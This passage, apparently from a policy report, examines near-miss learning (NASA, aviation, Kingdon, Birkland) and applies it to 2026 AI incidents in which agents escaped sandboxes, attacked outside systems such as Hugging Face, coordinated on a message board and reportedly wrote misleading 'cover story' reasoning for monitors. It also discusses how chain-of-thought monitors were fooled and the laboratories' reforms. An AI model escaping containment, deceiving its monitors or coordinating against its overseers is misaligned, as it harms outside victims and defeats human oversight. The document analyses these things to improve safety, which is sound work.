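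The revised test can then feed into an estimate of real risk. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks. The dangerous conditions arise in one task out of 10,000, the model does something harmful in 30% of those cases, and each harmful act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into a serious accident:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.3 × 1/1,000 = 0.03 serious accidents

Only the 30% resembles a measured value. It is close to what Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored in the simulated hacking exercise, where an AI auditor was trying to provoke them. Estimating the 1 in 1,000 would require something like the NRC's plant models, which don't exist for AI. Developers could more easily estimate the 1 in 10,000 by counting, in records they already keep, how often an agent got stuck on a task while it had a way out.

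## When do near misses lead organisations to change?

An organisation can record its near misses carefully and still conclude from them that it is safe. NASA did this twice with the space shuttle. Challenger broke apart during its launch in 1986 after a rubber O-ring seal failed in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke apart on its way home in 2003 because a piece of foam insulation had knocked a hole in its wing at launch. Both crews died, and NASA had known about both faults for years.

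### How NASA got used to damage

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. NASA tolerated one O-ring problem, then others, until flying with damaged seals became "normal and routine", as Vaughan (2006) puts it in *NASA Revisited*.

Each decision looked sensible at the time. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and their repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains that the pattern of damage misled them. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so engineers thought they had solved the problem. Some damage occurred in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected it to recur, and some was so common that it seemed normal. Foam damage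 was considered routine from the start, because NASA's designers had always budgeted for replacing damaged heat tiles.

The safe returns were weaker evidence than they seemed. Shuttles had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last one. Even if the chance of losing a shuttle had been 4% on every flight, 24 safe flights in a row would have been fairly likely:

(1 − 0.04)²⁴ ≈ 0.38

Vaughan blames NASA's organisation. She rejects the usual explanation, that individuals hid bad news, because everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings and the foam. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its budget and schedule didn't allow a thorough study of a fault the shuttle seemed to survive. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, so they passed the same reassuring judgement up at each review. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. OpenAI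 had a similar problem in July, when its leaders restarted the tests without understanding what their staff had learned about the message board.

Vaughan's theory explains how organisations can come to discount a warning, but not how often they do. Researchers study organisations after disasters and pay little attention to those that tolerated an anomaly and turned out to be right. Vaughan notes that the accidents NASA's reforms may have prevented are invisible in hindsight, and that little is known about organisations that began to discount warnings and then corrected themselves.

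### Why a lucky escape feels like success

Experiments avoid some of the hindsight problem. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but their ratings of the manager whose mission failed were significantly different.

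In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

This might have been reasonable if participants had learned from the near misses that failure was less likely, but the researchers concluded that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The experiments tested individuals with little at stake, so they don't show that a whole company would react the same way. They suggest that technical experience doesn't protect much against this reaction, since NASA staff were among those who rated the managers.

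The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern was the same for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

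*Interpreting Near Misses*, from the American Industrial Hygiene Association, a body for workplace safety specialists, calls the two readings of a near miss "resilient" and "vulnerable". A near miss is resilient if good work prevented the accident and vulnerable if luck did. Often both readings fit the same facts. A volunteer's refusal of the malicious code from AISI's test could mean that human review had worked, or that only one person's suspicion had stopped the code. AISI described the margin as narrow, which is the vulnerable reading and the one more likely to lead to precautions.

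### When a safeguard adds to the danger

Even an organisation that takes near misses seriously may respond in a way that creates new risks. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with two properties are bound to have accidents. Their parts interact in ways nobody planned or can easily follow, and they are tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads before people can understand and stop it. He calls these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

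On this view, another alarm or backup may prevent a repeat of the last accident, but it adds parts that can interact in new ways. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. OpenAI's package service was also a security measure, and the agents got out through it.

Perrow concludes that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* calls this too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy. Engineers can also make a system simpler. Disconnecting a test machine from every network removes one way for things to go wrong, whereas adding another monitor leaves the connection in place and adds more software. But agents need tools and data to be useful, so developers can't remove every connection, and Perrow's warning still applies to the ones they keep.

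### Brief openings for policy

Governments face a different obstacle, because many problems compete for officials' attention. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 theory that three "streams" run through politics at the same time, largely independently: problems that people want solved, proposed policies, and the political mood. Change becomes possible when advocates can connect all three, an opening Kingdon called a policy window.

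A disaster can create an opportunity for change by drawing sudden attention to a problem. Kingdon called such a disaster a focusing event, but thought it needed an "accompaniment", such as an existing worry or an already prepared proposal. The American nuclear regulator's programme for scoring near misses fits this account well, since a review committee had called for such analysis before the Three Mile Island accident.

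Thomas Birkland, who has studied focusing events since the 1990s, defines them more narrowly. The event must be rare and sudden, do harm or suggest greater harm to come, affect a particular community, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. He calls such an event a "potential" focusing event because nobody can tell until later whether it changed the agenda.

Birkland originally thought these events made the causes of a problem clearer and so helped governments learn. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, calls his earlier theory incomplete at best, and says an event may lead to no change at all. His cases show how little the response may depend on an investigation:

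- After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, many of whose provisions conservatives had wanted for years. The official commission reported in 2004.
- After school shootings, people blamed guns, video games, parents and much else. Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and money for school security, which were within its powers.
- After Three Mile Island, which did no visible damage, the nuclear industry argued that its layers of protection had worked.

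Change is therefore more likely when a workable proposal is ready, powerful people already favour it and the event fits the story the proposal's supporters want to tell. Several events close together also make change more likely. The transport experts Kingdon interviewed mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after a crash in Chicago and a mid-air collision over San Diego within about a year. Opponents of change benefit from delay because alarm fades and people start to consider what the remedy would cost.

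The AI incidents of 2026 meet some of these conditions. Developers disclosed many of them within a few months, which made each one harder to dismiss as a fluke. But they produced no pictures of wreckage, and a developer can describe limited damage as proof that its defences held, much as the nuclear industry did.

### The argument over AI warning shots

AI safety writers were arguing about this well before 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, made the pessimistic case in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), posted on the discussion sites Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. He treats COVID-19 as a practice run. He had urged colleagues to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought this should be far easier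 than restraining AI, because only a few researchers wanted the work, while enormous economic interests favour AI. Yet he wrote that, after a pandemic that killed tens of millions, the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

Soares considers two replies. The first is that AI may need only modest help from governments, a view he says he doesn't really understand. The second is that sensible advisers may have become more senior by the next crisis. He has some sympathy with this, but wants a reason to think they would be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

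Several commenters objected that he had generalised from one case. One listed threats that governments did act on, including the Y2K computer bug, asteroids and the insecure weapons of the former Soviet Union. They thought the outcome depended on factors such as whether the danger affected decision-makers personally, whether the harm was sudden and whether possible responses already existed. Another had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic and found it easy to influence. A third pointed out that campaigners normally expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform.

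American pandemic funding is a useful example of partial success. Supporters got $30 billion for preparedness into President Biden's main spending plan, but Congress later dropped it. According to one commenter, they had enough influence to get the money onto the agenda but too little public support to protect it from rival demands.

A defender of Soares replied that even the response to Y2K would not be good enough, because AI is harder than anything governments have handled before and they would have to perform better than they ever have. The defender said Soares put more hope in companies for the same reason. Another commenter suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading laboratories to slow down even if no law changed.

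Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large a response AI requires. The record on Y2K and Soviet weapons is encouraging if rules on containment and reporting would help a great deal, but if only a worldwide halt would be enough, the more relevant case is COVID-19. It is an imperfect test because scientists disputed whether the virus came from a laboratory, so the pandemic did not clearly support a ban on risky research. Logs from an AI incident can leave less doubt about what happened, though Birkland's cases suggest that people would still argue about what it meant.

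A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* thought a warning shot would be convincing if a model were caught subverting security in a way that only an attempt to escape could explain. OpenAI's agents defeated security measures in July, but pursuing a high score explains much of what they did.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks people put too much faith in warning shots themselves. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she writes that ChatGPT was a warning shot for her because she had already worked out what such an advance would imply. In her view, the world has missed several others because even experts couldn't agree on what was happening. Her argument resembles Kingdon's point about accompaniments, and it means that people who hope for a warning shot need to prepare before it comes.

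### Aviation and the shuttle

Civil aviation now has institutions that help it retain lessons from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

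The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. It chose NASA to run the system because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It can't punish anyone and is independent of the FAA and the airlines.

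Knowledge at Wharton quotes the business scholar and pilot Robert Mittelstaedt as saying that regulators and the public demand a detailed analysis after a plane crash, whereas a business that makes a mistake without breaking the law rarely faces a formal investigation. Better aircraft and training also made flying safer, so the reporting system doesn't account for all of the improvement. But *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* cites several studies from other workplaces in which analysing near misses and acting on them reduced later serious accidents.

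NASA was running a successful reporting system for airlines while failing to learn from its own shuttle flights. After Challenger, a presidential commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and were funded by the activities they were supposed to check. Budget cuts later reduced those staff and shifted more of the work to contractors. The deadlines for building the International Space Station also renewed the pressure to launch.

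According to Design World, the researcher Peter Madsen found that NASA staff recorded near misses better when leaders emphasised both safety and the importance of the project. The shuttle Columbia launched during a period of low reporting.

After the Columbia disaster, NASA rushed its reforms, even though rushing was one of the habits it was trying to change. It designed a new safety centre before the investigators had published their report, then found that the centre wasn't the independent authority they recommended. It also hired a contractor to change its culture. Vaughan recounts that NASA initially gave bidders three weeks over Christmas to submit proposals, and wanted data on cultural change within six months. The contractor's survey had a response rate of 40%.

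### Signs of real learning

These cases suggest five signs that an outsider could look for after an AI incident.

| Sign | Evidence of learning | What could be mere display |
|---|---|---|
| Changed defaults | Agents start offline, and a named person must approve any exception | A reminder to configure tests carefully |
| Power to stop work | Safety staff have halted runs without permission from those who wanted the results | A safety office funded by the project it checks |
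| Outside verification | An independent body chooses what to inspect and publishes its findings | A company's summary of its own reforms |
| Costs accepted | Late releases, cancelled tests, money taken from other work | A promise to put safety first |
| Fewer repeats | Fewer serious incidents per exposure, with equally thorough searches | Fewer reports |

Changed defaults matter because a safe default still works after staff have stopped thinking about the accident. NASA's safety offices show why the power to stop work has to come with independent funding. Large sacrifices are good evidence of change because organisations usually give up little for show, though a company may also delay a product for commercial reasons. NASA stopped flying for more than two years after Challenger, and some of its reforms still weakened over time. An outsider would therefore need to check all of these signs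 again after the first year or two.

Fewer repeats would be the most direct evidence, but it is also the slowest to arrive and the easiest to misread. Suppose a laboratory has five serious incidents in one year and two in the next. If nothing had changed and each of the seven was equally likely to fall in either year, the second year would have two or fewer about 23% of the time:

(1 + 7 + 21) ÷ 2⁷ ≈ 0.23

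Reports of minor near misses should probably rise at first, because staff who trust the reporting system will report things they used to ignore. If a laboratory's reports fall straight after an incident, it may have become safer, or its staff may have learned to keep quiet. Serious accidents can also be so rare that years without one prove little. The Columbia disaster came 17 years after Challenger, and for most of that time NASA could have pointed to its safe flights as proof that it had learned.

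## What did the laboratories change?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their sandboxes, extended their monitoring and made it easier to halt a test. Anthropic had most of its immediate measures working by the end of August, while OpenAI was still building many of those it had announced. In November Anthropic made a larger sacrifice by delaying the training of its next model, but said no incident had prompted the delay.

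### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's technical report lists most of its measures under the heading "Changes made", although many were still in progress. The table sorts the main measures by how OpenAI described them on 26 August.

| Measure | In force | In progress or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | A ban on direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work | Tighter limits on other research; repair or replacement of supporting services |
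| Sandboxes | Virtual machines and two separate network barriers for high-risk code | Continuous attacks on the defences by OpenAI's own models |
| Monitoring of chains of thought | Training and evaluation of frontier models; internal coding agents | All work in which a model has tools |
| 30-minute rule | Staff must pause activity that they can't clear in time | Automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert |
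| Power to stop a run | Staff on call may end an experiment | Rules on who decides to pause, notify victims or restart |

Despite the ban on internet access, high-risk work may still use a service that supplies cached internet content if a particular task needs it. OpenAI had such a service before the incident, and in May agents used it to write to Hugging Face. The new version has more controls, but like the package service, it is still software that connects agents to the outside.

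The 30-minute rule would probably have limited the damage on 19 July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor's alert, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A pause should therefore come within about an hour. On 19 July staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs.

It is less clear whether the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. The responders knew the activity was real but thought it didn't justify stopping a hacking test. Someone who takes the same view today could clear the alert as a false positive. OpenAI has promised a protocol that will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who decides what to do. The protocol would address the June mistake more directly, but OpenAI had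 not finished it by August.

OpenAI also plans to test its models' alignment throughout their lives, including those it uses only internally. This would fill a gap in its public assessments, which didn't cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The company restricted access to that model after the incident. Its plan of action doesn't mention shutting down related models.

Outsiders have checked OpenAI's account of the incident more than its reforms. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings and helped identify improvements, while Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents behaved. Neither could have audited all the reforms, because many did not yet exist. OpenAI says its internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the work.

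*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the steps good but prosaic and criticizes OpenAI for reflecting little on its decision-making and safety culture. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI describes its new network barriers in detail but says much less about why its leaders restarted the tests in July without knowing what their staff had found. OpenAI says it is still examining those practices.

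### Anthropic's reforms

Anthropic gave dates for many of its measures and said which ones it had taken in response to the incidents, so readers can separate these responses from work already under way.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status | Prompted by the incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days of Mythos Preview's training undone | February | Done | No |
| Freeze on changes to training environments | April, for about a month | Done | No |
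| Security drive | From early April | Most teams met their targets by early summer | No |
| Stop to hacking tests | 23 July | Tests had resumed by 31 August | Yes |
| Pause in higher-risk training environments | Several weeks before 31 August | Most resumed, some still paused | Yes |
| Real-time blocking | By 31 August | In use | Yes |
| Rules for testing partners | By 31 August | Partners asked to commit | Yes |
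| Suspension of live web access in internal evaluations | October | Announced as done | Yes, by the website cases |
| Delay in training the next model | Announced 30 November | Until January at the earliest | No, according to Anthropic |

For the February and April measures, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards. An agent had already broken into an outside system in January, but Anthropic didn't discover that until August, so the incident can't have motivated the measures.

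The most direct response to the July discoveries was a new filter that checks for an agent probing its sandbox, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. The filter blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a modified version for training, because a model that lost reward whenever a monitor caught it might learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour.

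The rules for outside testers correspond closely to what went wrong in Irregular's exercises:

- Hacking tests run offline by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation.
- Testers have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, before the real runs begin.
- They confirm that each task has a solution.
- The prompt states the limits as orders. "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access", which was false in July.
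- A monitor that knows the limits watches the run and can end it.

On 31 August Anthropic said it had "asked" partners to commit to these practices. By 9 September it was describing them as requirements for partners to run unreleased models without hacking safeguards. The offline default is a lasting change that suggests real learning, but no outsider has published a check of whether partners follow the rules.

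A good monitor also depends on people acting on its warnings. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left the flaws in place for longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

Monitoring also has a technical weakness, which affects OpenAI's plan too. When Anthropic ran its after-the-fact monitor on the Claude Mythos 5 break-in, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's case, by contrast, the monitor caught the incident because the model eventually wrote about the harm it had done, and would probably have missed it from the actions alone. Developers therefore seem to need one monitor that reads the chain of thought and another that doesn't. Anthropic said it would soon make its monitor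 harder to mislead, and meanwhile added a separate filter for this kind of incident.

### Google, Meta, Moonshot and Irregular

No comparable list of containment reforms is known from Google, Meta or Moonshot. Google's and Meta's cases came from Irregular's exercises, so a fix at Irregular could protect both companies even if neither changed anything. Moonshot's Kimi K3 case involved an outside company using a testing tool's default settings, so part of the fix is up to whoever tests the model.

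Irregular says it has fixed the underlying problems. Every known case of a missing barrier arose in its tests, so this fix may do more to prevent such failures than any one laboratory's reforms. The fix is also among the hardest changes to assess, because the public has little evidence of it beyond Irregular's own assurance.

### Did behaviour improve?

Newer Claude models do better in Anthropic's tests. Investigators went back to the points in the records where the earlier models had gone ahead with an attack and let Mythos 5.1 choose the next step.

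| Recorded incident | Original model held back | Mythos 5.1 held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 23% | About 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | About 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 17% | About 82% |

The differences are large, but each rerun covered a single step and began with a record of another model's misconduct. When Anthropic ran simulated exercises from start to finish, Mythos 5.1 still did something severely harmful in a third of them.

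The improvement also looks smaller when Mythos 5 isn't the starting point. On the 10-point scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Two-thirds of the fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 therefore only reversed the rise since Mythos Preview:

(4 − 2.4) ÷ (4 − 1.6) ≈ 0.67

The July reforms also don't account for much of the improvement. Anthropic describes it as a side effect of independent changes in training. It suspects that repairing flawed training environments helped, and much of that work began in the spring. Mythos 5.2 showed another large improvement in a later sandbox test, though it also suspected more often that it was being tested.

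The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. The most encouraging result is that attacks on outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when agents were given the instructions and software of a public product. This is evidence that better instructions help, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's newer models have become safer.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report from late November, gives contrary evidence. It cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They say recent internal models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also say some of the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" versions of it for their monitors. The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no rates, so the claims are hard to weigh against test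 scores. If the claims are true, they are a serious problem for OpenAI's plan, which relies heavily on reading chains of thought.

The website cases that Anthropic disclosed in October reveal little about whether its August reforms worked. The false police tip dates from 18 July, five days before the company stopped its hacking tests. The other cases have no clear public dates, so they could have happened before or after the reforms. The cases do show a gap in the reforms, because the offline default applied only to hacking tests and agents doing other evaluations could still use the live web until October. Southern reports that Anthropic then cut off this access.

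Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, but this did not prevent AISI, an outside institute, from starting one with the same model two days later. AISI gave its agents open internet access even though OpenAI had already announced the Hugging Face attack.

Only one known break-in, at WorkOS, began after August, and nobody has publicly named the developer of the model involved. The lack of other cases in those three months offers limited reassurance, because Google's case and the Medicare case each took more than three months to become public, and a break-in from September could easily still be unknown. It is slightly more reassuring than it would have been in the spring, because the laboratories are now searching harder.

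### "Pacing the Frontier"

Some people at the laboratories wanted to change the speed of development itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported on 30 July that more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as chief scientists and co-founders. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

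*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed, in a particular country or internationally. This could mean anything from a short delay to a halt lasting years, so people who signed the same letter could want quite different things. The group favours pacing mainly to reduce the risk of human extinction.

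Critics accused the signatories of seeking rules that would protect their own companies, of virtue signalling and of naivety about China. They also pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, which is a reasonable argument for government coordination. But that risk doesn't explain why a company couldn't take smaller steps in the meantime.

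The letter appeared after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack but before the public knew about the agents' message board. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes a debate that began with the letter and whose participants grew more alarmed as details of the attack emerged. The incident clearly influenced that debate, but it is less certain that it also led to the letter, because the letter's request concerned the automation of AI research, not the security of test environments.

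In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic unilaterally committed to bringing in such evaluators and had begun working with them by November. The evaluators could eventually provide the independent checks that most of the reforms lack.

### The delays of November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was voluntarily taking several costly steps. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to at least January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files that would let someone else run it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by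 January is unsatisfactory.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). One commenter on a LessWrong post (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*) thought Anthropic was giving up more than time, since it was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work.

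Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This supports Amodei's argument, because six weeks lost at that rate would equal about twelve weeks of progress a year before.

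The effect on safety may still be small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. A company can make a real sacrifice without much changing the wider race, because its rivals keep working and its own smaller-scale research continues. The group called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" a step in the right direction but thinks AI research and development should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

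Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company listed on the stock market, so investors didn't seem to treat the news as a serious loss. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have valued the prospect of fewer accidents. Even so, the rise makes it harder to use the delay as proof that Anthropic had put safety ahead of its commercial interests. The pause in releases could be better evidence if it lasts, because it holds back products that are ready to sell.

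### Evidence against a change of priorities

Development remained fast through the summer and autumn. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, was reporting results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 by early September, and had moved on to Mythos 5.2 by November. Each new model has new abilities that testers must contain, though fast releases don't prove carelessness, particularly when the newer models behave better. METR's researchers attributed much of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI, so the pressure on safety staff may continue to grow unless the company deliberately slows down.

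Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards organisation, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the temporary slowdowns were "a good first step". He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The last criticism fairly described OpenAI's unfinished plan but was somewhat too harsh on Anthropic's hacking tests, which already had real-time blocking.

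By November, many employees at both companies doubted that the strongest internal models could be released safely, according to Mills. Some told her they feared executives would choose profit over safety, or that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Others thought the problems could be fixed. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to its training delay.

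Staff and leaders at the two companies may disagree less about releases than about internal use. Keeping a model away from customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came mainly from an internal model. Anthropic made the same general point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

On 9 October OpenAI also announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers who worked on these problems, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

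The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect sensitive information even when it shares some of it with an evaluator, and a researcher could break a rule for a good reason. Outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was fair without seeing the messages and the policies. Whichever side is right, the dismissals could weaken OpenAI's new escalation system, which still depends on employees' willingness to report problems. A safety researcher who saw three colleagues dismissed might hesitate to contact an outsider, or even a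 manager.

### Which changes did the incidents cause?

A reform that follows an incident may have been coming anyway. Growing abilities can also cause both the incident and the reform, by making agents more likely to break out and giving security staff more reason to strengthen the defences. Anthropic's April drive, for example, was a response to more capable models and heavier use of agents. If it had started in August, many people would have taken it for a response to the break-ins.

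OpenAI says that many of its alignment methods were in development well before the Hugging Face attack and that it is now applying them more widely. The attack may therefore have led OpenAI to use these methods sooner or more broadly, rather than to develop them. Measures that address a specific failure, such as the monitoring of hacking tests and the work on the package service, are more closely linked to the attack. OpenAI presents them as lessons from it, and they match the weaknesses that its investigation found.

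Amodei wrote that the November delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". Unless he was mistaken or misleading about the motive, the delay is not direct evidence that Anthropic learned from the July incidents. The incidents may still have influenced the delay indirectly. Anthropic wrote in August that they had increased discussion of pacing, and that discussion preceded both of Amodei's essays. A newly listed company also has a reason to describe a delay as foresight, because investors might take a response to an incident as a sign of hidden trouble. None of this establishes a cause, so the delay is better evidence of how much Anthropic was willing to give up than of its reasons for doing so.

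The best-documented link is between OpenAI's announcement on 21 July and changes at Anthropic. Anthropic says the announcement prompted its own review, and it stopped all its hacking tests two days later. The review's findings led to the new filter and the rules for testing partners. The announcement also persuaded Anthropic to strengthen its sandbox, although its own agents had got out through a connection that was already open.

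## What did governments and outside investigators do?

By early December 2026, apparently no government had penalised a developer over the break-ins. Members of the US Congress had written bills and sent questions, and the European Commission was considering its first formal cases under the EU's AI Act. The most detailed outside investigation took place at OpenAI's invitation and on its terms.

### Six days at OpenAI

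Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days. OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data, and the number of agents' records they could read grew from about 285 to about 1,300.

Until their third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to the main organiser. A report written after two days would probably have been partly wrong.

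The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or concealed anything. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were good enough. OpenAI itself requested the question about whether ExploitGym's design had contributed, which was fair but also the most likely of the seven to shift blame onto the test.

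OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The investigators state that, apart from the cuts they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models because the records were too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that a code change submitted with stolen credentials was malicious. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

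They also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too.

OpenAI calls the work an "independent investigation", but critics said that no other industry would call it independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions and could cut the text, and it could decline to invite the same people after the next incident. In a Guardian article summarised by Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI said that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

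The investigators seem to have been fairly free to reach their own conclusions, but not to choose what they examined. They published unflattering findings and disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' main motive. Without them, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. But the agreement did not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, and no outside investigation of that takeover has appeared. The report is therefore good evidence about one week in July and provides very little evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

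### What a fuller investigation would need

On 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, deep investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

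Investigators looking for the root cause would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies addressed that cause. They would search the training data for similar incidents and, to be more thorough, could test the effect of removing parts of the data.

Anthropic announced its own agreement with METR in September. The table compares METR's proposal with the two agreements.

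| | METR's proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days | Eight weeks at first, extendable |
| Records | Complete records of relevant incidents | About 1,300, from a set period | Wide access, including outside the incidents' dates |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers, in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Running the models | All those involved | Sol, but not the main model | Not announced |
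| Causes in training | Included | Excluded | Not announced |

Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, although both sides must formally agree to any extension. These terms are much better than OpenAI's on time and access to staff, but they still depend on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic also doesn't say in its summary of the agreement who decides on redactions.

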